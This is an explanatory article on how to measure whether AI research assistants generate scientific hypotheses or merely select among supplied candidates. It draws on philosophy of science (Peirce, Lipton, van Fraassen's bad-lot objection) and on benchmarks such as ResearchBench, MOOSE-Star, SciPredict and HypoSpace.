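# Measuring whether AI research assistants generate hypotheses or only select among them

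## Proposing a hypothesis and choosing one

AI research assistants are computer systems that do parts of scientific work, such as searching the literature, writing and running code, analysing data and suggesting explanations. Most current ones are built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Their developers, and some of the scientists who use them, now credit them with proposing hypotheses. A hypothesis is a testable claim about how something works or what will happen, proposed before the evidence settles it.

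A person credited with the right hypothesis may have thought of it herself, or she may have chosen it from several ideas that had already been proposed. The result alone often doesn't show which happened. For example, when Google's AI co-scientist was used to explain how certain DNA elements spread among bacteria, its top-ranked hypothesis matched one that a London laboratory had reached but not yet published. The match did not show how much the scientists' question had already suggested the answer, or how many other ideas the system had produced. The difference matters when someone wants to use such a system on a problem that no expert has narrowed down first, as could happen under plans to automate alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as intended.

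### Coverage and selection accuracy

Generation means producing a hypothesis that nobody supplied to the system in the task, the prompt or the materials. Selection means choosing or ranking hypotheses from a set that already exists, whoever made it. That set is the candidate pool. Coverage is the probability that the pool contains at least one good hypothesis, and selection accuracy is the probability of picking a good one, given that the pool contains one. What counts as good depends on the test: it may mean true, or matching a known finding, or successful when someone runs the experiment. The chance of ending up with a good hypothesis is then

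success = coverage × selection accuracy

The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, not from data, because nobody can pick a good hypothesis from a pool that has none.

Suppose a system has coverage of 0.2 and selection accuracy of 0.9. When it must propose its own candidates, it succeeds 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). If the experimenter instead supplies a pool that contains a good hypothesis, coverage becomes 1 and the success rate rises to 90%, although the system has not changed. A system with the figures reversed (coverage 0.9, selection accuracy 0.2) would also succeed 18% of the time on its own, but only 20% of the time with a supplied pool. So two systems with the same final score can need different improvements, one in generating hypotheses and the other in selecting among them, and one will score more than four times as high as the other on a test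 with supplied candidates.

A system's selection accuracy depends on the pool it chooses from. Blind guessing is right one time in four when one of four options is correct, and one time in a hundred when three of 300 are. The wrong options also affect accuracy. A test-writer's decoys may be easier or harder to reject than the system's own wrong hypotheses, so a system that scores 0.9 on someone else's list may not do so on its own.

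### Systems that sample and rank

Most systems credited with hypotheses keep working after they write a first idea. Many consist of agents, which are language models that work through many steps using tools such as search, code and experiments. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) describes the AI co-scientist as running several agents in a loop that generates, debates and ranks ideas. An outsider sees a single hypothesis that nobody supplied, so by the definition above the system as a whole has generated it. But much of the work inside the system may have been selecting from ideas it had produced itself.

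Suppose only one sample in 100 is good. A system that stops after one try succeeds 1% of the time. If it draws 300 independent samples, the chance that all of them are bad is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so coverage is about 95%. Drawing many samples therefore gives even a weak proposer high coverage, and success then depends on which sample the system chooses. Picking at random from the 300 still succeeds 1% of the time, while a selection accuracy of 0.9 would raise the success rate to about 86%.

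A selector has to be very accurate to pick out the good ideas in this pool. Suppose an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models, approves 90% of good ideas and only 5% of bad ones. The pool holds on average three good ideas and 297 bad ones, so the judge approves about 2.7 good ideas and 14.9 bad ones, and fewer than one in six of the approved ideas is good.

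Some fields have a far better selector than that. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for computational research, found that the clearest successes with an audit trail pair a generator with an automatic checker. One such system, FunSearch, has produced real advances in mathematics by having a language model write programs and keeping those that pass an executable test. With a checker of that quality, selection is close to perfect, so the generator needs to produce a good candidate only rarely. In chemistry, by contrast, the same survey notes that ChemCrow's developers, who equipped a language model with chemists' software tools, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct from flawed outcomes when it acted as its own evaluator.

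*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* observes that the research literature treats generating hypotheses as largely solved and deciding which candidates are correct as the harder problem. "Solved" here means only that language models reliably produce fluent hypotheses that suit the field. A pool of 300 fluent but false hypotheses has a coverage of zero, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that how plausible a sentence sounds is only weakly connected to whether it is true.

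The figure of 95% also depends heavily on the samples being independent. Suppose the rate of one in 100 is an average over problems, and the model never produces a good idea on nine problems out of ten but produces one in every ten tries on the tenth. Three hundred samples per problem will then almost certainly include a good idea for the tenth problem and none for the other nine, so coverage is about 10%. A researcher who drew one sample per problem could not distinguish this case from the independent one, because the measured hit rate would be 1% in both.

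*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) treats a model given a problem description as having an implicit probability distribution over hypotheses, from which each prompt draws. More draws can uncover unlikely hypotheses, but not ones the distribution excludes. Rewording the same ideas helps even less because it adds no draws. A system that words each of 30 ideas ten ways produces 300 texts from only 30 draws, which gives it a 26% chance of finding a hypothesis that has a one-in-100 chance of appearing in each draw.

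Switching to a second model may not help much, because models trained on similar literature may reproduce the same consensus and the same errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* makes this point and recommends also varying the data, the assumptions and the search procedure. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Ding and colleagues raise a related concern that preference optimisation, the training step that pushes a model towards answers people like, makes its output less diverse. The paper also compares hypotheses from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot AI models to see how far the problem extends across companies.

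An experimenter can separate proposing from choosing by keeping every attempt, including those that people threw away. A bad final answer is a failure of selection if any attempt produced a good idea, and a failure of generation otherwise. Ding and colleagues list as a weakness of machine-written papers that someone may have picked the result afterwards from many runs. In that case, coverage reflects the system's ability, but selection accuracy reflects that of the people who picked the result.

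### What the task supplies

Help in finding a hypothesis can range from a list of options to nothing at all, with many degrees in between. Ignaz Semmelweis's investigation of childbed fever, retold in Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000), illustrates these degrees. The disease, often fatal, struck women who had just given birth in the hospital where Semmelweis was a physician. He considered epidemic influences in the district, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment as causes. Then he noticed that almost all the women who fell ill were in one of the two maternity wards. Medical students examined women only in that ward, and they came straight from performing autopsies. Semmelweis inferred that the students were infecting the women and had them disinfect their hands, and the fever receded.

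Imagine handing his problem to an AI system with more or less help:

| What the task supplies | In Semmelweis's case | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| The answer among options | A list of five causes, with infection from autopsies among them | Choose |
| The key source papers | The figures for both wards, and a report of a doctor who died of a similar fever after a student's knife pricked his finger during an autopsy | Connect two given pieces |
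| The research direction | Advice to look at what the students do before they enter the ward | Work out the mechanism |
| The question only | Why do women in one ward fall ill more often than women in the other? | Find candidate causes, then choose |
| Raw observations only | The hospital's records of admissions, illnesses and deaths | Notice what needs explaining, then explain it |
| Nothing | No records and no question | Find a problem worth having |

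This order is rough, since two well-chosen papers can reveal more or less than a vague direction. Even a question alone reveals a good deal. Lipton stresses that the contrast between the wards let Semmelweis rule out every explanation that applied equally to both, so whoever words the question as a contrast has already eliminated some candidates.

Selecting among given hypotheses has a long history in statistics. Bayesian methods compare models in a principled way, but Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* that these methods search only a set of candidates that someone defined beforehand. In their own system, a language model proposes families of models, then a numerical program fits each one and weighs it by the evidence. Because separate components handle generation and selection, it is easier to tell which one is responsible for a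 good result.

Agents have more trouble when they are given less to work from. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) is a benchmark that requires agents to propose mechanisms from observations. The best configuration tested, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fell short of a reference answer on one of the benchmark's scores by 22.7 points on easy tasks and 32.1 points on hard ones. A person had still decided which observations to give the agents.

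Contamination, the presence of a test's answer in the model's training data or in the documents it can search, can move a task up the scale without anyone noticing. A task may appear to supply only a question, but if the answer is in a paper the model was trained on, the system may be recalling it. Recall is neither generation nor selection in any interesting sense, though to an observer it looks like brilliant generation.

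### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science argued about this split long before language models existed. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) contrasted how a thinker finds a theorem with how he presents it to the public. The book gave philosophy the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" (Richardson, *Freedom in a Scientific Society*). These contexts only roughly match generation and selection, because a theory can need justifying even when it has no rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, advocates of the distinction held that having a new idea is a leap no rules can capture, and they left the study of it to psychologists.

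The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce called the forming of explanatory hypotheses "abduction" and considered it "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". In his schema, someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* relays an objection by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt: the hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so the reasoner must have thought of it before the inference began. Frankfurt considered reading abduction instead as a filter for deciding which ideas deserve a test, which would make the best-known logic of generating hypotheses a logic of selecting them, but he rejected that reading too.

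Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean inference to the best explanation, the rule that one should believe whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence. Lipton, its best-known defender, divided it into two stages, and *The Difference Between Generation and Acceptance of Scientific Theories* interprets him as trying to cover both generating theories and choosing among them. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen objected that scientists can choose only among the hypotheses they have generated, so the one they pick may be the best of a bad lot.

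In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén illustrates the point with an example adapted from van Fraassen. A man hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and his cheese disappears. He thinks of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. He picks the prank, which is the best of the three, but the real cause is a mouse, which he never considered.

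In *Is the Best Good Enough?*, Lipton (1993) splits the argument into two premises that correspond closely to the two factors of the equation. The ranking premise is that scientists reliably rank likelier theories above less likely ones. The no-privilege premise is that they have no reason to think the truth is among the theories they generated. Lipton compares believing a theory only because it ranks highest to concluding that Jones will win Olympic gold after hearing only that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain. In the equation, even when selection accuracy is 1, success only equals coverage, and ranking the candidates gives no information about coverage.

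In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued from history that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that their successors accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories just as well as the ones they held. He concluded that today's scientists are probably missing such alternatives too. His argument is stronger than van Fraassen's objection in one way, because it gives historical evidence of low coverage, while van Fraassen only asks what reason there is to assume coverage is high.

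One of Lipton's two replies is to compare a theory with its own negation, which guarantees that one of the candidates is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) and Dellsén both point out that a negation explains almost nothing. "There was no burglar" does not account for a broken lock, so nobody can properly rank it against an explanation that does.

His other, cleverer reply starts from the fact that scientists rank new theories with the help of background theories. If the ranking is reliable, the background theories must be roughly true, and since they came out of earlier rounds of generating and ranking, scientists must have been generating true theories all along. Dellsén answers that this argument uses "reliable" in two senses. It can mean that scientists rank theories as the evidence warrants, which they may do even when the evidence is misleading. Geologists,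 for example, long had better grounds for believing in fixed continents than in drifting ones. It can also mean that scientists rank theories by closeness to the truth, which would require true background theories, but no one who takes the objection seriously will grant that scientists can do this. The same ambiguity affects any AI judge, because its rankings may agree with everything in the literature and still be wrong wherever the literature is wrong.

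Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, offers a more promising reply, which changes the rule. He distinguishes lots that are bad through carelessness from lots that are bad through ignorance. A man who finds a mess in the kitchen and is furious with one roommate may not think of the other, though he would have if he had calmed down for a minute. Someone who has searched an unfamiliar forest for Bigfoot with every method he can think of, and found nothing, may have considered every easily available explanation and still know too little about the forest to conclude that Bigfoot is not there. Davey therefore allows belief only when a person has good reason to think both that the hypothesis is the best of those easily available and that it would remain the best if inquiry continued freely.

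Bad lots do not refute this version of the rule, because it permits belief only when there is evidence that the candidates include the true hypothesis. That is more or less the evidence van Fraassen said was missing. Davey shows that such evidence can exist, using a case he takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Jean Perrin wanted to know why tiny particles jiggle in a liquid. He argued that any cause outside the liquid would make the particles move in a coordinated way. He found no coordination, and so ruled out a whole class of rivals without having to think of each one.

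### Whether recombination counts

What counts as generation is still disputed. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) use three levels of creativity from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Combinatorial creativity joins existing concepts in new ways, exploratory creativity searches within a given space of concepts, and transformational creativity changes the space. They judge that current AI methods mostly stay at the first two levels.

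Sceptics can make a good case that joining known ideas is only selection on a large scale. If a program is given 1,000 concepts and asked for a promising pair, the list already determines all 499,500 possible pairs, and the program only has to find the right one. On this view, whoever compiled the list did the creative part. Some evidence fits this view. Shahhosseini and colleagues cite a comparison in which ideas scored 3.83 for novelty when the system drew on a structured graph of earlier research, against 2.44 for plain prompting of a language model. Sceptics would credit much of that gain to the graph. Shahhosseini and colleagues also cite findings that better retrieval often makes a model's output less varied, because the output stays close to the retrieved passages.

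The case for counting recombination as generation starts with human science. William Whewell, the nineteenth-century philosopher, thought that a central part of discovery was "colligation", the binding together of known facts under a conception that shows them in a new light. Semmelweis knew about the wards, the students and the autopsies before he had his hypothesis. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier explained the odd orbit of Uranus with two familiar ideas, gravity and a planet, and astronomers then found Neptune. If recombination does not count as generation, very few scientists have ever generated a hypothesis. The sceptic's argument also leads to a conclusion nobody accepts, that Newton only selected the *Principia*, because the set of all possible strings of characters is fixed in advance too.

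The defence has the stronger argument, but the sceptic is right about the 499,500 pairs. A computer can list and score them all, so they form a candidate pool in the ordinary sense, whereas nobody can list every possible explanation of childbed fever. A set counts as a candidate pool when someone can actually list and compare its members, and a combination from outside any such set is generated, however old its parts. Credit also depends on who brought the parts together. A system that finds two distant papers among millions and recognises that they bear on each other has done most of the hard work itself. If it is given the same two papers, it may deserve much less credit, even for a hypothesis stated in identical words.

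## Tests that supply the candidates

Tests are easiest to score when the experimenter writes the candidate pool. The model picks an option, and a program counts how often it picks the right one. Because the pool always includes the right answer, a high score shows only that the model selects accurately from that pool.

### ResearchBench

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchBench*, built a large test of this kind. They start from the assumption that most hypotheses join a research background to a few outside pieces of knowledge, which they call inspirations. Their example is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The background was the problem of adjusting a multi-layer model to fit data, and the inspiration was the chain rule from calculus. In symbols,

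h = f(b, i₁, …, iₖ)

where h is the hypothesis, b the background and each i an inspiration. Discovery then consists of finding the inspirations, composing a hypothesis from them and ranking the results.

The benchmark covers 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines, from cell biology to law. All appeared in 2024 or later, which lowers the risk of contamination. An LLM pipeline broke each paper into a research question, a survey of earlier work, the inspirations and the main hypothesis. Each inspiration is a paper that the original authors cited, represented by its title and abstract. The pipeline also checked that each inspiration was necessary to reach the hypothesis and that together they were sufficient.

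Five PhD students read 62 of the papers in full and compared them with the extracted parts. They found major errors in five papers, three involving the inspirations and two the hypothesis, so 91.9% had no major errors. Counting minor errors in six research questions lowers the figure to 82.3%. The students worked in physics, chemistry, materials science and astronomy, so nobody checked the papers in the other eight disciplines. They also rarely read the same paper, so the check can't measure how much experts would agree on what inspired a hypothesis.

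In the retrieval task, the model receives the research question and a pool of 75 papers, two or three of which are the true inspirations. A third of the decoys are papers that the source paper cites or that have titles similar to its own, a third come from the same discipline, and a third come from unrelated disciplines. The model keeps three papers from each of five groups of 15, then picks three of the 15 it kept.

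In the composition task, the model receives the true inspirations and writes a hypothesis. An LLM judge scores the hypothesis from 0 to 5 by how many of the published hypothesis's key points it contains, and Liu and colleagues convert the score to a percentage. In the ranking task, the model compares the published hypothesis with each of 15 decoys, once in each order. A model wrote five of the decoys from wrong inspirations and ten from only some of the right ones.

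| Task | Chance | Lowest score | GPT-4o | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, keeping 15 of 75 | 20% | 33.7% | 83.4% | 83.4% (GPT-4o) |
| Retrieval, keeping 3 of 75 | 4% | 11.9% | 45.7% | 45.7% (GPT-4o) |
| Composition | None defined | 42.6% | 53.4% | 57.5% (Qwen Plus) |
| Ranking | 50% | 38.1% | 59.6% | 81.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

These percentages measure different things. Retrieval scores were the furthest above chance, with GPT-4o at more than eleven times the chance level in the final round. A composition score of 53.4% is about 2.7 points out of 5. A score of 2 means one key point was used almost as in the paper, and a 3 means two were. So even when given the right papers, the models typically recovered only part of the published idea. The models differed most on ranking, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 scored about 81% and no other model reached 60%.

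The ranking scores also hide a strong bias towards whichever hypothesis comes first. When the order was swapped, Llama-3.1-8B changed its choice on 92% of pairs and GPT-4o on 62%. GPT-4o chose the published hypothesis in both orders for only 27% of pairs, when random guessing would give 25%. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for falsifiable research ideas, treats a verdict that flips with the order as a comparison the judge cannot resolve, because averaging the two orders would hide the flip. By this standard, GPT-4o could barely rank these hypotheses, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly could, choosing the published one in both orders for 78% of pairs.

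Memory of the published papers probably explains little of these results. When Liu and colleagues repeated the tasks on papers published after July 2024, GPT-4o's retrieval score fell only from 45.7% to 45.2% and its composition score from 53.4% to 53.2%.

### Retrieval and new associations

Liu and colleagues read the retrieval scores as a sign that models can surface new associations, perhaps because training captured links between fields that scientists had not recognised. The test can't support that much, because each source paper already contained the link and the experimenters put the linked paper on a list of 75. A model only had to recognise that paper as relevant.

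The decoys also made this easier than the chance level suggests. In the first round, GPT-4o kept 55% of the close decoys, 10% of those from the same discipline and 2% of those from other disciplines. A program that discarded the two more distant groups and chose at random among the remaining papers, about 27, would keep roughly 55% of the true inspirations in the first round and 11% in the second. GPT-4o did much better, so it did more than sort by topic, but 11% is a fairer baseline than 4%.

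The question in one of the paper's worked examples is how to design a tunable absorber for terahertz radiation. The first inspiration listed is a paper about detecting terahertz radiation, with "terahertz" in its title. Many failures came where the connection was less obvious, which is where a new association would be most valuable. Of 100 retrieval errors that Liu and colleagues examined, 56 occurred because the model judged relevance by overlap in titles or abstracts, and another 23 because it missed useful papers from other disciplines that used different terms.

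*MOOSE-Star* (Yang and Bing, 2026) gives a better idea of what happens when the pool grows. Using papers from October 2025, Yang and Bing asked models to find the one true inspiration among 15 papers, where chance is 6.7%. GPT-4o scored 48.4%, the much newer GPT-5.4 scored 51.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.9%. A small model trained for the task scored 54.4%. This small model then searched 3,035 papers arranged in a tree of related topics. It reached the right paper at position 813 on average, compared with about 1,518 for a random order, so it cut the search by less than half. Some of the loss may be due to the tree, since one wrong turn near the top can delay the search a lot, but a knockout tournament among the papers did worse, with an average position of 988. The whole scientific literature is far larger than either pool, at about ten million papers by Yang and Bing's estimate.

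Their results also show how much the composition task helps a model by supplying the right paper. For hypotheses that need one inspiration, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote an acceptable hypothesis in 9.5% of attempts from the background alone, and in 18.9% when it was also given the right paper. For hypotheses that need three, it succeeded from the background alone in only 0.23% of attempts. Replacing the right paper with a similar one lowered their trained model's score from 5.0 out of 12 to 3.4 with the closest substitutes and to 2.8 with the most distant.

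Newer models have improved more at composing than at retrieving. On the same 12-point scale, GPT-4o scored 6.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 7.8. But GPT-5.4's answers were almost twice as long, and a scale that rewards recall of the published idea favours long answers.

### Ranking by a model's own probabilities

Researchers can find out which hypothesis a model favours by asking it which is best or by reading scores from its own probabilities. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* compares the two methods on 1,323 papers from ResearchBench. Each paper comes with 16 candidates, the published hypothesis and 15 decoys, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time.

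The procedure handles each candidate separately. The researchers give the model the background, the research question and then the text of one candidate. At every position a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a single pass shows how strongly the model expected the candidate's actual wording. The score is the average surprise:

S(h) = (1/n) Σ −log p(xₜ | all earlier text)

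Here xₜ is a token of the hypothesis and n is the number of tokens in it. The candidate with the lowest score ranks first. The model never compares two candidates, and the test doesn't prompt it for a judgment. A second version of the score uses logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities.

In results pooled over seven open-weight models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, the surprise score ranked the published hypothesis first for 33.1% of papers and the logit score for 32.8%. GPT-5 does not expose the numbers this method needs, so the researchers showed it all 16 candidates and asked for the five most plausible in order. It put the published hypothesis first for 16.6% of papers and in its top five for 41.7%, compared with top-five rates of 62.1% for the surprise score and 31.25% for chance. The highest first-place rate in the study, 53.1%, came from the logit score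 of Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. But that was the best of 14 combinations of model and score, picked after the results were in, and the rate for Gemma 2 2B with the same score was only 13.5%.

The study also reports that GPT-5 placed the published hypothesis above a decoy in only 37.4% of pairs, which it describes as worse than random ordering. That comparison understates GPT-5's performance, because the researchers counted the published hypothesis as losing to all 15 decoys whenever it was missing from the top five. Under that rule, random ordering would win about 27% of pairs, not 50%.

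If a model's probabilities favour good hypotheses that the same model passes over when asked, developers could improve selection without a better model. The study doesn't test this directly, because GPT-5 only answered prompts and the open-weight models only supplied probabilities. The closest evidence comes from comparing it with ResearchBench, where Llama-3.1-8B picked the published hypothesis in both orders for 5.8% of pairs when prompted. In the study, the surprise score from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, from the same family, ranked the published hypothesis above a decoy in 74.3% of pairs. This suggests that small models' probabilities contain information that is lost when they answer a question. Running both methods on the same model would test this directly.

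It is unclear what that information is about. The published hypothesis and the background come from the same paper, so they may share phrasing, and the researchers warn that the real hypotheses may simply be more fluent than the decoys. Under the logit score, all seven models agreed on the published hypothesis for only three of the 1,323 papers, which is hard to explain if they were all detecting scientific merit. GPT-5's misses are also ambiguous, because the prompt asked for plausible hypotheses while the answer key contains the one that scientists pursued, and no one has tested whether the decoys are false.

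Recognizing a hypothesis by its probability would not amount to generating it either. The same probabilities govern what a model writes when asked for an idea, but the likeliest of 16 hypotheses may still be one that the model would almost never write.

### Questions beside whole projects

A model may also choose well in a quiz but badly in research. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. Its Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE) contains 1,125 questions that are either multiple-choice or have short answers a program can check. They come from 43 research scenarios in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, such as predicting the product of a reaction. The best scores were 0.71 in biology, 0.60 in chemistry, 0.75 in materials science and 0.60 in physics. By comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a widely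 used set of general science questions.

SDE also includes eight projects. In each, the model proposes candidates, a simulator or other program evaluates them, a fixed rule keeps the promising ones, and the model proposes again. Scores on the questions and projects were often correlated, but there were exceptions. One was transition metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom. No model did well on questions about them, yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found the most polarisable complex among 1.37 million within 100 proposals. A hundred random picks would have had about a 1 in 13,700 chance of including it.

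Planning how to make a molecule showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on questions about retrosynthesis, working backwards from a molecule to its ingredients. When the task was to plan a complete route, the language models did not outperform traditional software, and the older GPT-4o did better than GPT-5.

This is probably because the projects require different abilities than the questions do. With the metal complexes, the simulator supplied the knowledge that the questions tested, so the model only had to notice which changes helped. A synthesis route fails if any step fails. If each step independently had an 85% chance of being right, a five-step route would be right only 44% of the time.

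A good project score does not show that a model is capable of open-ended generation. Song and colleagues chose the goal, the space of candidates, the simulator and the selection rule. The models searched the pool of 1.37 million candidate complexes very efficiently. The project on finding equations that govern a changing system comes closer to generation, because nobody can list every possible equation. The language models beat PySR, a standard program for the task, but people had already decided which data needed an equation.

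### Forecasting which idea will work

Choosing between hypotheses is valuable in itself when testing them takes a lot of work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) draws on an experiment in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. Wen and colleagues gave a model a research goal and descriptions of two methods, and asked it to predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks.

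The pairs and their results came from AI conference papers, with 6,000 pairs used for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair included at least one idea published after the knowledge cut-off of GPT-4.1, the main model. GPT-4.1 was right on 77% of pairs when it was trained on past results and given a tool for searching earlier papers, and on about 52% without the training.

A prediction counted only if the model named the same winner in both orders. Wen and colleagues call 52% no better than guessing, but *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) puts random guessing at 25% under this rule, because a guesser has to be right twice. Both figures can be correct, depending on how the model guesses. A model that guesses afresh each time scores 25%, while one that always picks the longer description,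 for example, is consistent and scores about 50% if length is unrelated to success. The untrained model's 52% could therefore reflect some real knowledge or none.

The system outperformed people, but the comparison was small. On 45 pairs about language models, the system scored 64.4% and majority votes among five expert researchers scored 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised the human score to 60%. On 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, about half of them machine-generated, the system was right 21 times (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. These pairs compared a new idea with an existing baseline, so a forecaster could score above 50% just by knowing how often new ideas fail.

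Wen and colleagues looked hard for shortcuts the system might be using. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas did not mislead the system. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of superficial features that might affect its choices. Across the 289 they tested, accuracy averaged 81.3% where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed to the loser. The system therefore relied somewhat on such features, but was usually right even when they pointed to the loser.

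Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. They held out 869 of the dataset's 11,488 pairs for testing. The model scored 77.1% on these, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, its score fell to 45.7%, about level with GPT-5. Much of what it had learned was evidently specific to language tasks, which limits its use as a judge of unfamiliar ideas. Mule and colleagues have not yet measured how well it would shortlist ideas in a working research system.

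None of these forecasters has to produce an idea. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead give systems only a field's past papers and ask them to produce up to five ideas.

### Flaws of supplied pools

Answer options give a model useful information even when the wrong ones are carefully written. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to test whether models could predict the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Expert reviewers checked that the wrong options were scientifically sound. When the models were asked about the same experiments without the options, accuracy dropped for essentially every model family.

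Some of that drop comes from losing lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to 20% of questions and guesses the rest. With four options it scores 40% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), and without them it scores 20%. If it can also rule out two wrong options on every question it doesn't know, its multiple-choice score rises to 60%, although it still can't produce any more of the answers itself. A benchmark that reports only the 60% gives the model three times the score it would get without options. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, offers every question both with and without options, so anyone can measure the difference.

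A model can also pick the right option without a sound reason. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before choosing, its accuracy was 48%, compared with 77% when they trained it on outcomes alone. Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning to get their small model to give reasons. The version that scored highest on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, at 67.5%, often gave thin reasons, such as one idea being "more recent", even where the descriptions contained no dates. Such a model may be a useful filter, but its choices do little to help a scientist work out what to try next.

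The most serious flaw is that these tests always include a right answer. A model never has to conclude that every candidate is bad, but a scientist looking through 300 machine-written hypotheses may have to. SciPredict gives some reason to doubt that models could do this. Across all its question types, models scored between 14% and 26% and human experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without running the experiment and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were.

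Benchmark designers could test for this by removing the right answer from some pools and giving credit to a model that rejects all the remaining candidates. ResearchBench would need only a small change. Its retrieval prompt always asks for three papers, so a model cannot answer that none of the 75 would help.

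## Tests with a known set of right answers

A test does not need a list of candidate hypotheses if its designer builds an artificial world that follows a known rule. The system receives observations from that world and has to explain them. A program can then check any proposal against the rule, even one that nobody expected. Unlike ResearchBench, such a test can measure how well a system generates its own hypotheses.

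### Counting the hypotheses a system misses

Several hypotheses often fit the same observations equally well. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from such problems, each small enough for a program to list every hypothesis that fits, called the admissible hypotheses. In one type of problem, the model is told which parts of a network respond when each one is disturbed, and it proposes a diagram of what causes what. In another, it sees a stack of blocks from above and proposes a 3D arrangement that obeys gravity. In the third, it proposes a logical formula that links two parents' traits to a trait of their offspring.

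The model makes N proposals. A proposal is valid if it fits all the observations, and distinct if it differs from every earlier proposal. A program then computes three scores:

validity = valid proposals / N

uniqueness = distinct proposals / N

recovery = distinct valid proposals / number of admissible hypotheses

Suppose 20 hypotheses are admissible and two systems make ten proposals each. Nine of System A's proposals are valid, but they cover only three hypotheses, and the tenth is invalid. Its validity is 90%, its uniqueness 40% (four distinct proposals out of ten) and its recovery 15% (three hypotheses out of 20). System B makes ten distinct proposals, six of them valid, so its validity is 60%, its uniqueness 100% and its recovery 30%.

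A benchmark that only rewards correct answers would rank System A higher. But if each of the 20 hypotheses is equally likely to be the true one, recovery equals coverage, so System A's pool contains the truth 15% of the time and System B's 30%.

Two real models differed in much the same way on networks with six parts. GPT-4o had a validity of 72.8% but a recovery of only 6.7%, while Claude Opus 4 had a validity of 59.3% and a recovery of 51.1%. Validity counts a correct idea every time it appears and recovery counts it once, so a large gap between them shows that a system repeats a few safe ideas. Chen and colleagues usually asked for as many proposals as there were admissible hypotheses. The gap then equals the share of proposals that were valid repeats, which was about 66% for GPT-4o and 8% for Claude Opus 4.

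Stronger models had the same problem once the set of admissible hypotheses was large enough:

| Problem | GPT-5 validity | GPT-5 recovery | Gemini 2.5 Pro validity | Gemini 2.5 Pro recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with six parts | 100% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Networks, 160 admissible | 100% | 71.2% | 100% | 72.4% |
| Blocks, 27 admissible | 100% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 95.1% |
| Blocks, 125 admissible | 100% | 75.2% | 100% | 64.8% |
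| Formulas, basic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Formulas, extended | 74.9% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Formulas, full | 65.1% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 47.4% |

On the largest network and block problems, every proposal was valid, so the whole loss came from repetition. On the formula problems, both models also made many invalid proposals.

Chen and colleagues explain the repetition by the shape of the distribution from which a model draws. If the draws are independent,

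expected recovery = (1/M) Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))^N]

where M is the number of admissible hypotheses and p(h) is the chance that one draw produces hypothesis h. Suppose a model only ever produces valid hypotheses, but three of the 20 take up 96% of its draws and the other 17 share the remaining 4%. Ten draws will recover about 17% of the set on average, compared with 40% for a model that favours none of them. After 100 draws the figures are 33% and 99%. Validity is 100% throughout.

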